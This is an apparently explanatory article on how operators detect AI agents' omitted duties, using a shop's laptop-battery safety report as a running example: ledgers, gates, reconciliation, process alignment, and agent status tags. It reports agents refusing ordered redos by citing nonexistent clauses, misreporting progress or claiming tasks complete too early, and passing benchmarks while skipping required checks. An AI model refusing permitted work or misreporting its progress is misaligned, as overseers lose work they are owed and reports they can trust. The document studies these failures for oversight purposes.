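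The shop could use two settings, sending the agent an automatic reminder after one hour and alerting a person after 12 hours. A false alarm at one hour would do almost no harm. If the reminders led the agent to produce 40 of the 50 missing reports and changed nothing else, the person would receive 30 alarms instead of 70, and ten of them would be real.

The log should record the early alarms as "pending" rather than "violated". Otherwise, a shop that counted its one-hour alarms would conclude that the agent omits 20% of its safety reports, when the true figure in this example is 5%.

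## Keeping a record of open obligations during the run

Without a running record, a check at the end of a session has to work out from the transcript what the agent still has to do. A separate program can instead keep a ledger, a list of obligations that it updates after every event. If the operator stores the ledger in a database outside the agent's prompt, it survives a crash or the handover of a case to another agent. Timers and end-of-session checks then only have to read the open entries.

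### Opening and closing an entry

If the safety team's form requires the laptop's serial number, which only the customer can read, the ledger entry for the safety report might change as follows.

| Event | Change to the ledger |
|---|---|
| The customer mentions the swollen battery | The program opens an entry for a report on this laptop, due in 24 hours |
| The agent finds that the form needs a serial number | The program marks the entry as blocked until the number arrives, with the same deadline |
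| The customer sends the number | The entry is open again |
| The safety team starts requiring a photograph | The program revises the entry and keeps the old version |
| The agent submits the form and gets an error | The program logs the attempt, and the entry stays open |
| The agent tells the customer that it has filed the report | None |
| The safety team's system returns a report number for this laptop | The program closes the entry and stores the number |

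If the battery had turned out to belong to a phone from another shop, the program would have marked the entry as cancelled and recorded why. Deleting the entry would have removed the evidence that anyone had considered the duty.

The program closes the entry only when it has the report number, because closing an entry too early does more harm than leaving it open too long. If an entry stays open after the agent has filed the report, somebody gets a needless reminder and finds the report in the safety team's system. But later checks skip closed entries, so if the program closes one when there is no report, nobody looks for the missing report.

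Some products use "receipt" for weaker evidence than this. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares several formats for signed receipts of agent actions. In Agent Receipts, an open specification by Otto Jongerius, the platform that runs the agent signs the receipt. In a proposed internet standard by Tom Farley, a proxy between the agent and its tools signs a receipt for its own decision to allow or refuse access. Neither receipt comes from the safety team's own system, so neither should close the entry.

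### Who may cancel a duty

Researchers in multi-agent systems have studied records like this for decades. In 1999, Munindar Singh proposed describing what one agent owes another as a commitment with a life cycle, and in 2002 Pinar Yolum and Singh used commitments to specify protocols that agents could execute. A commitment has a debtor, who owes an action; a creditor, who is owed it; and a condition that brings the commitment into force. In an example from *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012), a physician commits to offering a patient the available slots if the patient requests an appointment. *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems* (2014) uses the term "commitment machine" for the program that manages a commitment's life cycle.

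| Operation | Effect | In the laptop case |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes on the commitment | The battery remark commits the agent to filing a report |
| Discharge | The debtor performs the action | The safety team's system accepts the report |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The agent decides not to file |
| Release | The creditor gives up the claim | The safety team says that it needs no report |
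| Delegate | Another party becomes the debtor | A shop employee takes over the filing |
| Assign | Another party becomes the creditor | The manufacturer takes over product safety and now receives the report |

Naming the creditor makes clear who can release the agent from a duty, which the shop's policy doesn't specify. Suppose the customer says, "Don't bother with a report, I just want my money." The agent owes the report to the safety team, so the customer can't waive it, and the entry should stay open.

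Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether agents make this distinction. In scripted workplace chats, an agent promised an employee that it would do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final. In some runs, a colleague with no authority over the promise told the agent not to do it. Without a policy on who could cancel, Qwen3.8-27B failed to keep the promise in 89% of these runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. The colleague's message doesn't account for all of these failures, because the two models also failed to keep 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. Those figures are partly due to one type of request that left out text the agent needed, so both models asked for the text instead of acting.

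A one-paragraph policy on who could cancel led both models to check more often with the person who had made the request. With the policy, their rate of dropping promises without asking was no higher than when nobody had tried to cancel.

Smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged when the person it had made a promise to cancelled it, but carried out the promise anyway in 69% of runs. When Wei and colleagues had five models keep a ledger of their own commitments, four of them stopped carrying out cancelled promises. gpt-6-luna needed both a policy on who may release a promise and a ledger showing whether that person had done so. It behaved correctly in 49% of runs with the policy alone and in 83% with both.

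### Showing the record, giving directions and refusing actions

A program can show its ledger to the agent, use it to give instructions, or use it to block calls. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, from September 2026, compared these options on the same simulated projects. In the main test, an agent ran a ten-step purchasing project over a 44-turn conversation. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one partway through and changed some prerequisites. The user also referred back to finished steps without wanting the agent to repeat them.

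The record was a state machine containing the steps, the prerequisites of each step and any repeats that the user had authorised. Neither the agent nor the user could set a step's status directly, because the program always calculated it. A step was "cancelled" if the user had cancelled it and "done" if the program had a valid receipt for it. Otherwise it was "blocked" if a prerequisite was unfinished, and "to do" if not. The researchers counted six kinds of error:

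- **Re-execution:** the agent repeats a finished step without authorisation.
- **Superseded execution:** the agent performs a cancelled step.
- **Premature execution:** the agent performs a blocked step.
- **Omission:** the agent does not perform a step that the user has requested and that is ready.
- **Unrequested execution:** the agent performs a different step from the one requested.
- **Refused redo:** the agent declines to repeat a step after the user has explicitly ordered a repeat.

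An episode succeeded only if it contained none of these errors. The table gives the results for Qwen3-235B without per-turn reasoning, with 128 episodes in each condition. The last row shows an additional test in which the agent wrote its own ledger and no program checked it.

| Condition | What the agent received | Successful episodes | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The project brief and the conversation | 38% | 35 |
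| Checklist | Also the exact status of every step, after each message | 55% | 0 |
| Directives | An instruction for the requested step, such as to perform it now or not to repeat it | 84% | 2 |
| Enforcement | The same instructions, with a gate that refused cancelled, blocked and already finished steps | 98% | 0 |
| Agent's own ledger | The status lines that the agent had written earlier | 70% | 4 |

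The checklist eliminated omissions without any gate. Directives and enforcement improved results further by preventing wrong actions, mainly the agent performing cancelled steps or repeating finished ones. In this test, an operator who cares only about omissions could therefore get most of the benefit from an accurate list that the agent can see.

However, these omissions were easier to prevent than the missing safety report, because the user had asked for the step in the message the agent was answering. The laptop's customer never asks for a safety report, so the experiment doesn't show whether a checklist would help as much with a duty that nobody mentions.

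The agent's own ledger led to more successful episodes than the accurate checklist, which may mean that writing down a status influences a model more than reading one. But the agent still repeated work when it kept the ledger. In 24 of the 26 repeats the researchers examined, it had already marked the step as done.

A searchable memory worked poorly as a substitute for a ledger. In another test, the agent kept the brief and the last two exchanges, and software retrieved the five earlier exchanges most similar to the current message. No episode succeeded, and the agent made 157 omissions. The exchanges most similar to the current message may not include the ones that determine what the agent has to do now.

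The differences between conditions depend on the model. Using per-turn reasoning, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 80% of episodes with the transcript, 80% with the checklist, 88% with directives and 95% with enforcement. On larger projects of 15 steps, the smaller Qwen3.6-35B made 79 omissions in 128 episodes with only the transcript.

In the main test, a receipt was a line in the agent's own reply with the step's code and a new work-order number. This showed that the agent had matched the request to the right step, but no outside system confirmed that anything had happened. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test in which every step was a software tool that wrote the work-order number to a file. With 50 episodes per condition, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 34%, 62%, 96% and 98% of episodes under the conditions in the first four rows of the table, respectively. These tools never failed, so neither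 test covers a submitted form that returns an error.

### Omissions that remained behind the gate

The researchers also ran the enforcement condition with projects of different sizes, with and without per-turn reasoning. Qwen3-235B made 68 omissions over 1,280 episodes, and the researchers traced them to three causes.

| Cause | Omissions |
|---|---|
| The program marked a step as blocked when it was ready | 35 |
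| The program told the agent to perform the step, but the agent declined | 17 |
| The agent tried to perform the step but gave a wrong code or work-order number | 16 |

In 21 of the 35 wrongly blocked cases, the agent submitted a correct booking and the gate refused it, so the gate caused some of the omissions. A language model had compiled the record from the user's brief and later changes, and it had made mistakes. Of the 35 cases, 16 had a prerequisite with no completion code, so the program could never mark it as done. Another 15 still listed a cancelled step as a prerequisite, and in the other four the prerequisites depended on one another in a circle.

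A program can find these three defects without knowing the correct plan. The researchers' validator flagged every episode that contained a wrongly blocked omission. They calculated from the logs that the system would have refused no correct bookings if it had enforced only unflagged plans and given directives without refusals for the rest.

Twelve of the agent's 17 refusals came from runs with per-turn reasoning, and in nine of those the agent cited a "project terminated" clause that did not exist.

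The researchers also deliberately corrupted the record to see which errors did the most damage. Among episodes with a single corruption, a step falsely marked as done caused a failure in all 12 cases, a lost "done" mark in 7 of 14, and a missing prerequisite in none of 16. After a false "done" mark, the agent usually followed the instruction not to repeat the step, so the gate had no action to block.

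These results support closing an entry only when there is a receipt for it, and keeping the receipts in a separate log that nobody can edit. When the researchers recalculated the "done" marks from such a log, they recovered the correct decision at 409 of the 417 points where corruption had changed it.

Even a correct record can mislead the agent if the program links a message to the wrong entry. When the researchers had another model reword the user's requests, matching accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%, which lowered success with the gate from 100% to 78% on 64 of the 15-step projects. Most of the mismatches came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the program matched to a neighbouring equipment step. The program then reported the step to the agent as finished or blocked, and the agent skipped it. Agents that had only the transcript did no worse with the reworded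 requests. With two returned laptops, the same kind of error could attach one laptop's report number to the other's entry.

### Why refusing wrong actions does not supply missing ones

The enforcement condition combined directives with refusals, but only the directives could have prevented omissions, because a refusal never adds an action. A scripted agent that tried to perform every request and tracked nothing succeeded in 99% of episodes because the gate refused its wrong attempts. An agent that attempted nothing would have failed every episode with the same gate.

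The gate's success also depended on how the agent responded to the directives. In another test, the researchers moved the directives from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, and success with the gate fell from 98% to 66%. For Qwen3.6-35B on the larger projects, it fell from 97% to 26%. The gate applied the same rules as before, but an agent that ignores a directive can attempt the wrong action, have it refused, and never perform the right one.

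The researchers then put a gate into the airline part of τ²-bench. A language model compiled 16 rules from the airline's policy, each forbidding certain changes to a booking or a customer's compensation. With the gate, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of runs with a wrong change to the database fell from 54% to 35%. Showing the agent the relevant policy facts raised success to 52%, and a warning that the agent could override raised it to 49%. The differences between the three methods were too small to establish which was best.

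The gate made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, whose success rate was 73% without it and 75.5% with it. Without the gate, this model broke the 16 rules in 3.5% of runs, compared with 24% for the larger Qwen3-235B. Most of its errors were wrong details in permitted changes, such as the wrong flight, and the rules did not cover these errors.

The airline results provide little evidence about omissions, because none of the 16 rules requires an action and 24 of the 50 tasks called for no change to the database. Preventing a wrong change could be enough for success on those 24 tasks, but the agent still had to make the right change itself on the others.

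### When several agents share the work

A ledger also has to show who is responsible when one agent passes work to another. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a separate responsibility. The delegating agent must follow up on the work from the moment it makes the request. The receiving agent becomes responsible for the work only when it agrees to do it. It later submits the result with evidence, and the delegating agent checks the evidence before either agent's responsibility ends.

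If the support agent asks a second agent to file the safety report and gets no reply, the second agent has no duty yet, and the support agent still has to find someone to file it. If the second agent agrees but misses the deadline, the support agent has to find a replacement. In tests on reasoning, coding and tool use, this method beat other ways of coordinating agents by up to 18.7 points on task performance. Nguyen and colleagues did not report omissions separately. Their responsibility score, which rose by 10.2 points, averages task completion with how often agents reported tool failures, changed course and resolved the failures.

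*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes iCORE, a system that tracks obligations across a whole group of agents. It keeps one graph of what the agents did and another, the obligation graph, of what they still have to do, with evidence linking the two. Each obligation has at most one assignee. Moving it to another agent requires a recorded event and evidence that the new agent can do the work, for example that it has access to the right tool. The last assignee stays on record after the work is settled.

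An obligation in iCORE has one of eight statuses:

- **Open:** the agents have identified the work, but nobody can start it yet.
- **Ready:** an agent can start.
- **Blocked:** the work is waiting for a recorded condition.
- **Closed:** the agent has finished carrying out the work.
- **Submitted:** the result is waiting for a check or for other results.
- **Accepted:** the result has passed its check and can count towards the task.
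- **Rejected:** the result has failed its check.
- **Invalid:** the work is unusable under the application's rules.

Submitted work therefore still counts as unresolved. If the second agent submitted a safety report with the wrong order number, the group could not yet report the return as complete. The group can report completion only when no relevant obligation is unresolved, accepted work covers every required part of the task, no required part has failed, and no action still under way could change the result.

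Before iCORE requests a repair, it saves the list of affected obligations, and it later compares the repaired state with that list. An obligation that has disappeared without evidence of completion, replacement or a valid exclusion counts against the repair, so an agent cannot improve the record by removing a difficult obligation.

Zhang and colleagues compared a version that only observed the graphs with one that also sent the agents a diagnosis and checked their repairs. The score for required work rose from 64% to 79% in controlled runs and from 36% to 67% in runs with a language model. The version that only observed did worse than the best system with a partial view, which scored 67% and 50%, so keeping a complete record was not enough to improve the work. The language-model comparison used only 18 pairs of runs with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which chose from a limited set of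 proposals. Acceptance also depends on the quality of the checks, since a check for only a report number would accept a report on the wrong laptop.

### Asking the agent how far it has got

Asking the agent for its status would be simpler than collecting receipts. *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, also from September 2026, tested how accurate such reports are. The researchers told agents in τ²-bench to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, which meant that the agent needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. They worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulated service.

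Seven of the 11 models that completed the full set of telecom tasks included a tag in at least 93% of their messages, and the other four did so in about 10% or fewer. Among the seven, accuracy depended on the stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the correct tag in 91% to 99% of messages before they had changed anything, in only 6% to 12% between their first change and the completion of the task, and in 87% to 89% after the task was complete.

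Most of the wrong tags in the middle of a task were for a stage the agent had already passed. Across the five models that did worst at this point, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags marked the task as complete. If a ledger relied on these tags, the outdated ones could lead to repeated actions and the premature ones would hide omissions. In one run, an agent declared a task finished although the measured connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200.

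Newer models had a different weakness. GPT-6 Astra's tags were always correct in the middle of a task, but only 48% were correct after it was completed, once the researchers had removed formatting that their program could not read. The wrong tags after completion all named an earlier stage, so a ledger based on them would leave finished duties open.

In a separate test with eight models, the researchers compared two ways of deciding when a run should stop. Runs that relied on the agent's status tag completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than runs that stopped when the agent made no further tool call. The agents' instructions also differed, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole gap. Of the runs that relied on tags, 22.7% stopped because the tag was missing and 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early. A program that reads status reports therefore needs a rule for handling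 a missing report, and that rule should not assume the agent has finished.

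## Comparing expected events with independent records

A ledger contains an entry only if the program that keeps it detected the trigger. If the program misses a customer's remark about a swollen battery, every later check of the ledger still passes. Reconciliation means matching a list of expected events against a list of observed ones and explaining each difference, as a bookkeeper does with a company's cash book and bank statement. It can catch a trigger the program missed because it takes the triggers from a different record.

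### Building and matching the lists

Suppose warehouse staff inspect every returned laptop and tell the support agent whenever they find a swollen battery. The agent then has 24 hours to file a safety report. The shop could reconcile the findings with the reports in four steps.

1. Build the expected list from a source that the agent does not write. The inspection records qualify, but the agent's own notes on the returns do not.
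2. Choose a key that identifies the same item in every record. An order number fails when one order contains two laptops, so the serial number is safer.
3. Choose a time window. For findings made in March, the search for reports has to run until the last deadline on 1 April, plus any delay in delivering the records. It also has to start before March, because the agent may have filed a report when the customer first mentioned the battery, days before the laptop reached the warehouse.
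4. Match the items one to one, so that a single report can't cover two batteries, and classify everything left over on either side.

A scheduled program can make this comparison every night without waiting for a call from the agent. It would treat any unreported finding less than 24 hours old as pending.

The expected list must be independent of the agent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that compares the changes an application approved with the changes an agent's operation actually made. The agent supplies neither list, because a check against its own account would amount to "self-attestation". The expected list can also lose its independence by sharing a source with the agent. If the agent and the reconciliation program both receive the warehouse's findings through an export that omits ten laptops, the agent files no reports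 on those ten and the expected list includes none, so the comparison shows nothing missing.

### Forty swollen batteries

In a hypothetical month, the warehouse finds 40 swollen batteries. The agent's log contains 35 calls to the reporting tool, and the safety team's register contains 34 reports. Matching the three records by serial number produces four groups.

| Batteries | Call in the agent's log | Report in the register | Explanation |
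|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Yes | Yes | The agent filed the report |
| 1 | No | Yes | An employee filed the report |
| 2 | Yes | No | The agent's call took no effect |
| 4 | No | No | One customer withdrew the return, and the other three are omissions |

The policy in this example requires no report once a customer has withdrawn the return, which leaves three batteries that the agent never tried to report. Because the two failed calls also produced no reports, the safety team is missing five required reports. The two problems are worth counting separately because they need different repairs. Somebody has to resubmit the two failed reports and fix the form, and find out why the agent never tried to file the other three. The traces may show that the warehouse's findings never reached the agent, in which case a better agent would not help.

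Comparing totals would hide most of this. Two calls failed, but the totals of 35 calls and 34 reports differ by only one because the employee's report offset one of the failures. If the shop compared the 40 findings only with the 35 calls, it would count five omissions instead of three and miss both failures.

### Starting from the calls or from the batteries

Auditors distinguish between checking that recorded transactions took place and checking that the accounts include every transaction they should. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, calls the first "existence or occurrence" and the second "completeness" in its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*.

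Under the UK regulator's standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017) (Updated September 2025)*, an auditor testing existence may select items from the accounts and look for evidence of them, while an auditor testing completeness may select items that should be in the accounts and check whether they are there.

A review of the agent's 35 calls is an existence test. The reviewer can look up each laptop in the inspection records and confirm that it had a swollen battery, and all 35 calls pass. A more thorough reviewer would also search the register for each report, find two missing, and conclude that 33 of the 35 calls worked, or 94%. Both reviewers would miss the three omissions, which are among the other five laptops, for which the agent made no call. Starting from the inspection list, the shop finds that 34 of the 39 required reports exist, or 87%.

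Professional auditors also make this mistake. The accountancy body ACCA, in notes on its monitoring of audit firms, describes auditors who checked a company's recorded debts to suppliers against invoices instead of looking for unrecorded debts. ACCA suggests examining payments and invoices dated after the end of the accounting period, since a later payment can reveal an earlier debt.

The inspection list may also be incomplete, and the shop can test it in the same way. If a recycling firm later finds a swollen battery that the warehouse missed, the shop learns of a report that should have been on the expected list. If a safety report has no matching finding, either the report is wrong or the inspection missed something. The shop can also compare the number of laptops received with the number inspected. Similarly, the PCAOB standard requires auditors to test whether the data a company gives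 them are complete, or to test the company's controls over their completeness.

### Aligning a trace with the steps that a model requires

Process mining is the analysis of event logs from business processes. One branch, conformance checking, compares each recorded trace with a model of how the process should run. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main techniques. The first derives rules from the model and tests each trace against them. The second replays the trace through the model and notes where a required step is missing. The third, alignment, looks for the permitted run closest to the recorded one.

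Declare is a language for writing the model as a set of rules. Its response rule is the temporal formula used for the laptop policy, in which a trigger must eventually lead to an action. *Aligning Event Logs and Declarative Process Models for Conformance Checking* (de Leoni, Maggi and van der Aalst) gives the example of a travel agency that must send every questionnaire it creates. Declare permits anything that no rule excludes, which suits agents because they can reach the same result through different sequences of lookups. Declare directly inspired the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez.

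A rule check reports whether a trace complies. An alignment also shows what would have to change. It pairs the recorded run with a permitted run, using three kinds of move:

- A matched move pairs a recorded event with the same step in the permitted run, and costs nothing.
- A log move is a recorded event with no counterpart in the permitted run.
- A model move is a step in the permitted run with no counterpart in the log.

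An omission appears as a model move, which is a step in the process model with no matching event in the trace. For example, an agent's trace might contain the warehouse's finding, a lookup and a refund, with a penalty of 1 for every unmatched step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded run | Battery finding | Lookup | Refund | None |
| Permitted run | Battery finding | Lookup | Refund | Safety report |
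| Cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total cost is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and the only unmatched step is the missing safety report.

However, a second alignment has the same cost. If the program drops the battery finding from the permitted run, the rule no longer requires a report. The lookup and refund still match, and the finding becomes a log move that costs 1. Because the costs are equal, they give no basis for choosing between two explanations: the agent omitted a report, or the finding should not have been there.

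The insurance example by de Leoni and colleagues contains such a tie. The log records an insurance check but not the medical-history check that must accompany it. Adding the missing check has a cost of 4, and so does deleting the recorded one. Both alignments also include a cost of 2 for a questionnaire that nobody sent, so each totals 6 and both are optimal.

An operator can break the tie by setting different penalties for different steps, which de Leoni and colleagues allow. If deleting a battery finding has a penalty of 10 and adding a report still has a penalty of 1, the alignment with the lowest total penalty always identifies the missing report. The higher penalty for deletion is reasonable here because an inspector saw the battery.

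Alignment tools often report a fitness score, which is 1 minus the cost of the best alignment divided by the cost of an alignment that matches nothing. In the laptop example with equal costs, an alignment that matches nothing has three log moves and four model moves, so the fitness is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. If the trace contained 17 more routine events that matched the model, the fitness would rise to 1 − 1/41, or about 0.98, although the agent still never filed the report. To find omissions, the shop should therefore count the model moves for safety reports instead of averaging fitness over many returns.

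An alignment, like any check of a response rule, needs a trace that contains the trigger. The shop would first have to add the warehouse's findings to the traces and create a trace for any return the agent never opened.

### Comparing the final state of a database

A program can also ignore the order of events and compare the final database with the expected one. *τ²-bench*, the customer-service benchmark, scores agents partly this way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, also lets an agent take any route to the required outcome. Its test program detects when the two databases differ and lists the fields that don't match. A difference can mean that a required row or update is missing, for example if the safety register has no report on the laptop.

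The comparison has to be exact, down to the type of the value. In one case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, a user wanted an automatic email reply switched off. The agent stored text where the system expected a true-or-false value. The call succeeded, and the agent quoted the stored value and the time of the update as proof. But the system treated any non-empty text as "true", so the automatic reply stayed on. Checking only that the value had changed would have missed the error, which a check of its type caught.

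EffectMatch also counts repeated changes. It compares the approved changes with the actual changes as multisets, which are collections that ignore order but keep duplicates. The result is "exact" if the two multisets match, "diverged" if they differ, and "indeterminate" if the program can't establish that it has observed every change. If a shop approved a refund and two safety reports as one operation, and the agent filed only one report, the multisets would differ. They would also differ if the agent accidentally issued a second refund. For twelve business tasks, Zhang and colleagues used the request and the initial data to write the expected outcomes before each run. EffectMatch accepted all the correct runs and rejected the faulty ones in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

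But EffectMatch makes this comparison only when the agent carries out an operation, so it would miss a report that the agent never started to file. To catch that omission, the shop would have to compare the register with the expected reports at the deadline. It would also have to derive the expected state for each new case from business rules, whereas a benchmark's designers can write that state in advance.

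Even a perfect comparison misses required steps that don't change the database. An agent may skip an identity check, a request for confirmation or a warning to the customer, and the final rows can still be correct. *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore adds a yes-or-no check of the agent's final response in 30 cases.

Benchmarks count many runs as successful even though the agent violated a required procedure. *Willful Disobedience* examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score on *τ²-bench* and found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%). In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the required calculator.

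Newer models have the same problem. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient to obtain care. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule. Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but did so while following the procedure in only 52.5%. Of the 254 runs, 164 lacked a necessary permission, 126 included an action or message without the required evidence, and 88 included a prohibited action; some runs had more than one of these failures. Many of the failures therefore involved an omitted step, such as asking for the patient's consent, but the 28% covers all rule violations, not only omissions.

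*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such successes "corrupt". Vasudevan and colleagues cite earlier work on *τ-bench*, the predecessor of *τ²-bench*, in which 27% to 78% of reported successes concealed a procedural violation.

### Skipped checks that happened to do no harm

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) directly measured one kind of hidden omission, in which the agent changes data without making a required check but still reaches the correct final state. For example, an airline's policy allows a customer to cancel a booking within 24 hours of making it. A customer says she booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the date. If she told the truth, the database ends up correct, but skipping the check would also let a customer who lied make a cancellation that the policy forbids.

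The method works on finished traces and builds on ToolGuard, which translates a written policy into a small checking program for each tool that changes data.

1. The detector finds each call that changed data, such as a cancellation, and runs the checking program for that tool with the same input values.
2. The checking program requests the information it needs, such as the booking date.
3. The detector searches the earlier part of the trace for a lookup that returned this information. A different lookup counts if it would have supplied the same facts. A list of available flights, for instance, also shows that a particular flight is available.
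4. If there is no such lookup, the detector reports a near-miss.

The customer's own statement does not count as a lookup. Step 3 is the difficult one, and Rabinovich and colleagues compared two ways of doing it on about 400 runs that one of them had labelled by hand. The first was to have a language model read the trace. This found 71% to 100% of the near-misses, and 74% to 100% of its reports were correct. The second was to have a language model write a search program in advance. Claude Sonnet 4's program made no errors on the labelled runs. GPT-5.1-Codex's program also found every near-miss, but 59% to 65% of its reports were false alarms because it failed to recognise lookups that the agent had made.

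The perfect result is based on few cases. Roughly 28 of the labelled runs (about 7%) contained a near-miss, and only one person labelled them.

The researchers then used the program written by Claude Sonnet 4 to test six models on the 50 airline tasks in a corrected version of *τ²-bench*, with four attempts at each task. The table shows near-misses as a share of the runs in which the agent called a data-changing tool at least once, since a near-miss could not occur in the other runs.

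| Model | Runs with a data-changing call | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 8.4% |

Qwen2.5-72B's low rate is partly misleading because the model often changed data when it shouldn't have, which increased the number of runs in the denominator, and it failed more tasks than any other model. Near-misses made up between 4% and 8.5% of each model's 200 runs.

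The agents most often skipped the check that a new flight was available before moving a passenger to it. In other runs, they did not look up the customer's current payment methods and relied on the one in the original booking, which might no longer have been valid.

These rates come from one airline policy and from models that have since been replaced. The detector also depends on ToolGuard's translation of the policy, so it can't detect a skipped check if the checking program omits that check. Because the detector starts from a call that changed data, it tests only preconditions and would not detect that an agent never filed the laptop's safety report.

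### Gaps in the records themselves

A missing entry is evidence of an omission only if the record would have contained the action had it taken place. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Zhao and colleagues describe an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. A mail gateway records the deliveries and a separate server records the approvals. For one email, the server's log contains no approval. If that log is complete, that email alone contradicts the claim that the agent followed the policy. For another email, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour, so the verdict is "undecidable". Likewise, if the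 shop's register lost a day's entries, unmatched batteries from that day belong in a separate group until somebody has asked the safety team about them.

Many logging systems use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Editing or deleting an entry breaks the chain. This protects recorded entries but does not show that every event was recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a log, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

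Sequence numbers can reveal some missing entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that numbers its entries and reports gaps in the numbering separately from altered entries. Someone with enough access could still rewrite the entire log with new numbers and fingerprints. Detecting that requires a copy of the latest fingerprint, stored where that person can't change it.

Which program assigns the numbers also matters. Suppose the agent makes 35 calls and the network loses the record of the 17th. If the agent's software numbers each call before sending the record, the log jumps from 16 to 18. If the log numbers the records as they arrive, it runs from 1 to 34 with no gap.

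A loss at the end of the sequence is harder to detect. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of agents, note that a gap becomes visible when the next entry arrives. If the network loses record 35 and the agent then stops, no later entry arrives to reveal the loss. A closing record with the total number of calls would help, as would a heartbeat that carries the latest record number.

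Numbering the calls cannot reveal the three omitted safety reports, because a call the agent never made does not use up a number. Numbering can only help show that the log contains every call that went through a particular channel.

Actions can also take place outside that channel. The employee's report in the battery example appeared in the register but not in the agent's log, and an agent with a web browser could produce the same pattern by filling in the safety team's form directly. Reconciling the two records in both directions exposes these reports. It would miss an email from the agent to a safety engineer who never entered it in the register, because neither record would show it. The shop would then count the battery as one that nobody had tried to report.

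Sardianos and colleagues propose that, before the system starts work, operators publish a list of the channels they record and the ones they know they don't. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that never existed from evidence that has disappeared. EffectMatch is stricter and refuses to start an operation if it finds a route for lasting changes that it can neither observe nor block. Zhao and colleagues require an independent record that every relevant action must reach, but accept that no set of records can rule out an action that bypassed all of them.

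For the safety report, the shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by wording the duty so that only an entry in the register fulfils it. An email to an engineer then doesn't count, so the shop can establish that a required report is missing without searching every mailbox. It would still have to search them to find out whether the agent had tried to report.

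## Asking a language model what is missing

Reconciliation needs a second record of the triggers, such as the warehouse's inspections. The original laptop case has no such record, because the only sign of the swollen battery is a sentence in the chat. A language model can read that sentence, the returns policy and the trace, so the simplest check is to ask a model whether the agent left anything undone. Models are much less reliable on this question than on questions about what an agent did.

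### Lines missing from a poem

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, June 2025), an early test, gave 14 models a complete document and a shortened copy, and asked which parts were missing from the copy. A short program could solve these tasks. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub, and each copy lacked about a tenth of the lines or numbers. The score, F1, combines recall with precision, which is the share of reported items that were really missing, so a model could not do well by listing the whole document.

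The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code changes, where no model scored above 40%. Models found inserted lines much more easily than deleted ones. The three models tested on foreign insertions scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle with a trace that has only one missing safety report.

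Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input as it produces each word. A model can't attend to a deleted line as it can to an inserted one, because the deleted line has no position in the input. To test this explanation, they put the words "missing line" wherever a line had been deleted. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look. An operator can't use this method on a trace, because placing the marker requires knowing what is missing.

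In mid-2026, the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models. Those models are now old, and current ones may do better. Even a perfect score would not show how well a model can review an agent, because a reviewer has no complete trace to compare with the one it is given.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested models as judges of worked solutions with a required calculation deleted. The judges approved 78% to 99% of these solutions, and the largest judge approved 95.3%. But the judges were asked whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer a deleted step, so approval was not always a mistake. Similarly, if an operator asks whether the agent handled a return correctly, a model may say yes because the refund was correct, even if the agent skipped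 a required action.

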